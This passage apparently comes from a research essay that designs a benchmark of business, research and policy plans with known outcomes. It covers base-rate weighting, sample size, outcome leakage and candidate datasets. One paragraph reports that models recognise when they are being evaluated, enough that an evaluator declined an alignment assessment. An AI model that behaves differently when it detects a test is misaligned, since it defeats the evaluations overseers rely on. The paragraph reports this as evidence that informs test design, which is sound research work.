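A higher weight isn't always better. In the first formula, a weight of 1 means ignoring everything in the plan except its reference class. The right weight depends on how much the planners' claims reveal about the outcome, which we can learn only from the outcomes. Suppose again that the base rate is 10%, and consider the plans whose planners claimed an 80% chance of success. If 15% of those plans succeed, the best answer is 15% and the best weight is 0.87. If 40% succeed, the best weight is 0.5.

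With the second formula, Bayes' rule calls for a weight of 1, but only if the base rate is right for the plan and the claim contains no information about that rate. Real data rarely meet both conditions. A rate from a poorly matched class should get less weight. Dentists may claim more than café owners because they know that dental practices last longer, in which case the claim already contains part of the base rate.

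The researchers can find the best weights by fitting the same equation to the outcomes, with the log-odds of success in place of the model's answer. If the best weight on the base rate is 0.8, a model that gives it 0.3 is neglecting the base rate, and one that gives it 1.1 is relying on it too much. The equation for outcomes should include only correct rates, because an invented rate can't affect whether a café survives.

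Igoe and colleagues used outcomes in this way to judge how strongly models react to evidence. They compared the size of each change in a model's log-odds with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true. The changes were generally too large, so shrinking them all by the same factor would have made the models more accurate.

### How many plans a rare outcome requires

The test needs many plans because successes are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 plans succeed, a rate of 2%, and that a model can pick out 100 promising plans that include 10 of those successes. The promising plans then succeed 10% of the time, and the other 900 succeed 1.1% of the time. An investor would value this skill highly, because the promising plans succeed five times as often as the average plan.

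The skill barely affects the Brier score. A model that assigns the two groups probabilities of 10% and 1.1% scores 0.0189, compared with 0.0196 for one that always predicts 2%. A test would need about 3,700 plans, including about 74 successes, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A test with 500 plans would have only about 10 successes and would usually miss the difference. Ihlamur and colleagues had only 53 successes, so their best language model's average precision of 0.034 had a plausible range of 0.017 to 0.074.

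Extreme optimism is much easier to detect. If a model's estimates for 100 of these plans average 20%, they imply 20 successes. About two will occur, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers need the outcomes of all 3,700 plans, but they could ask the models about only the 74 successes and a random 1,000 of the failures, then count each of those failures about 3.6 times when scoring. Each conversation covers one plan, so the changed proportions can't affect the model's answers. With seven versions of each plan, this cuts the conversations per model from 25,900 to about 7,500 and slightly reduces precision.

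### Keeping the outcomes out

Telling a model to ignore information about later events isn't enough. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, asked models to forecast interest rates from a set of economic figures and to use no other information from after May 2002. Two prompts gave the same figures but different dates, 2005 and 2030. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same forecasts for both, but none did. Researchers running the test could do a similar check by changing the dates on a plan, though passing it wouldn't prove that a model has no information about the outcome.

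It is safer to use only outcomes from after the training cutoff, and safer still to publish the models' forecasts before anyone knows the results, as Csaszar and colleagues did with Kickstarter projects. But Xu and colleagues point out that each question expires once its answer is known. The test would therefore need new plans for each generation of models.

Searching the web for similar cases can also reveal outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 forecasting questions each and found pervasive leaks, including from pages updated after the cutoff. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found substantial leakage with both ordinary prompts and unfiltered searches. A model in this test should therefore search only a fixed archive of documents saved before the plan's date.

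Some leaks are harder to notice. The Product Hunt data include how many followers each startup's makers have, but Ihlamur and colleagues collected those counts in 2026, even for launches from 2019, so successful founders had years to gain followers after the launch. Removing the counts lowered average precision by only 0.008, which could be due to chance.

The choice of plans can leak information too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that fewer articles appear about a company after it shuts down, so a program that writes questions from later news will tend to leave such companies out. Choosing the plans from a complete list of applications avoids this problem.

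### Disputed classes, careless graders and recognised tests

Experts may disagree about the right reference class, and the weight depends on which one is used. For example, a programming interface launched on Product Hunt in 2022 could be compared with all launches that year, 0.5% of which led to a Series A round, or with launches in its category, nearly 3% of which did. If the founder claims a 50% chance and the model answers 5%, the weight is 0.56 using the 0.5% rate and about 0.85 using the 3% rate. The researchers should list the defensible classes in advance, accept any of them from the model, and report the scores for each. To choose one class for the main result, they could check which class's rates best predicted outcomes in earlier years.

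Graders may give credit for any statistic, even one that isn't a base rate for success, such as "70% of small businesses use social media." Human graders would mark a sample of replies first, as in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026). In that study, two experts marked 40 projects independently and settled their differences before the researchers validated an automatic grader. The sample for this test should include planted replies with irrelevant figures, invented figures, or correct base rates that don't affect the verdict. An automatic grader that gives these replies credit shouldn't be used to mark the rest.

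Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model too often mentioned that it was being evaluated. The paper also found that all the models studied distinguish internally between tests and real use, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one.

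A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if some versions look more like tests than others. A neutral summary followed by a request for a probability resembles an exam question, while a founder's pitch looks like ordinary use. The researchers could write the requests in the style of real users and count how often models mention a test in each version. If the counts differ widely, a gap between versions 1 and 7 may come partly from recognition. The comparison between versions 4 and 5 would be less affected because only one number changes.

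### Four treatments and what would count against them

Researchers could use the same plans to test ways of improving the answers. They would add each treatment to both the reference version and the typical founder's version.

| Treatment | What the model gets | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate prompt | An instruction to start from how often similar plans succeed | More base rates in the answers, but no better Brier score |
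| Premortem | An instruction to imagine that the plan failed and explain why | Estimates that fall equally for plans that succeed and plans that fail |
| Retrieved cases | The 50 most similar earlier plans, whatever their outcomes | No better Brier score than with 50 random plans or the base rate alone |
| Trained model | Training on earlier plans with known outcomes | Gains that disappear on a kind of plan left out of the training |

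All four should also have to beat a simple statistical correction, which rescales an untreated model's probabilities to fit the outcomes of earlier plans. In Igoe and colleagues' study, such a correction improved calibration almost as much as training did, but it can't change the ranking and it needs past outcomes. Telling the models to start from 50%, the correct base rate for that test, improved calibration a little but made the ranking worse, so a base-rate prompt could also do harm.

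The test should also include a kind of plan that usually succeeds, because a premortem that simply lowers every estimate would make the forecasts for those plans worse.

Lee proposes an experiment on clinical trials that would vary the outcomes of the retrieved cases given to models. The models would see related successes only, failures only, both, or both with an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee expects that successes alone will make forecasts worse than no cases at all. If they don't, the models are probably not treating the cases as a sample from a reference class.

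The test is hardest for the trained model, because knowledge of one field may not help in another. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it achieved between 26% and 70% of the Brier-score performance of a model trained on all three. Its probabilities were still on roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at ranking hypotheses. The small models from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* could be a starting point for research plans, but they learned only to compare pairs of ideas, so they would need further training on single plans.

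### Where the plans could come from

No existing dataset meets every requirement, but several could supply part of the test.

Kickstarter is the easiest source for business plans. Campaign pages are real pitches, failed campaigns are as easy to collect as successful ones, and results arrive within weeks. But reaching a funding goal doesn't show that a business will survive, so the test would also need records from lenders or grant programmes. The Product Hunt data already link launches to later funding rounds, but the public version leaves out product descriptions. About 80% of launches with working websites had no match in the funding database. Ihlamur and colleagues counted these launches as failures, so the true success rate may be higher than 0.78%.

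For research plans, clinical trial registries offer the most cases. Vivalt's economics registrations cover both research and policy, and the replication package preserves the source documents and results. Researchers would have to turn effect sizes into successes and failures, for example by counting an improvement of at least 0.1 standard deviations as a success. The main sample has only 36 papers, so they would also need many more studies.

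The World Bank keeps the best record of how policy projects turned out. Its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) rates finished lending projects, mostly on a six-point scale. The IEG publishes the full dataset for download as *World Bank Project Ratings* and updates it quarterly. Researchers would have to match each rating with the document the Bank wrote before approving the project. Most ratings come from desk reviews of the Bank's own completion reports, so they may partly reflect how the Bank describes its work.

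According to World Bank IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024), 83% to 84% of projects in the financial years 2020 to 2023 were rated moderately satisfactory or better. The dataset is especially useful because the outside view here is to expect success, so a model that has only learned to rate plans pessimistically would do badly.

British government projects are less suitable. *Major projects data*, from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), provides yearly reports and links to more detailed departmental files. But the annual report by NISTA (2026) assesses the risks to projects still under way, not how they turned out. NISTA has also cut the portfolio from over 200 projects to 81, keeping mainly those that cost more than £1 billion and support a top government priority. Success rates from before and after the cut won't be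 comparable, and researchers would have to follow the dropped projects elsewhere.

The test could also use bills in Congress. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, gives the example of predicting from a bill's text whether it will pass either house. The list of bills is complete, including those that failed. But passing a bill, like raising money for a business, shows only that a plan has won support, and a popular policy may still not work.

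A first version of the test could combine new Kickstarter campaigns, clinical trials and World Bank projects. In Csaszar and colleagues' sample, 37% of Kickstarter projects reached their goals, less than half the World Bank's success rate. A model that gave every plan the same probability therefore couldn't be well calibrated on both.
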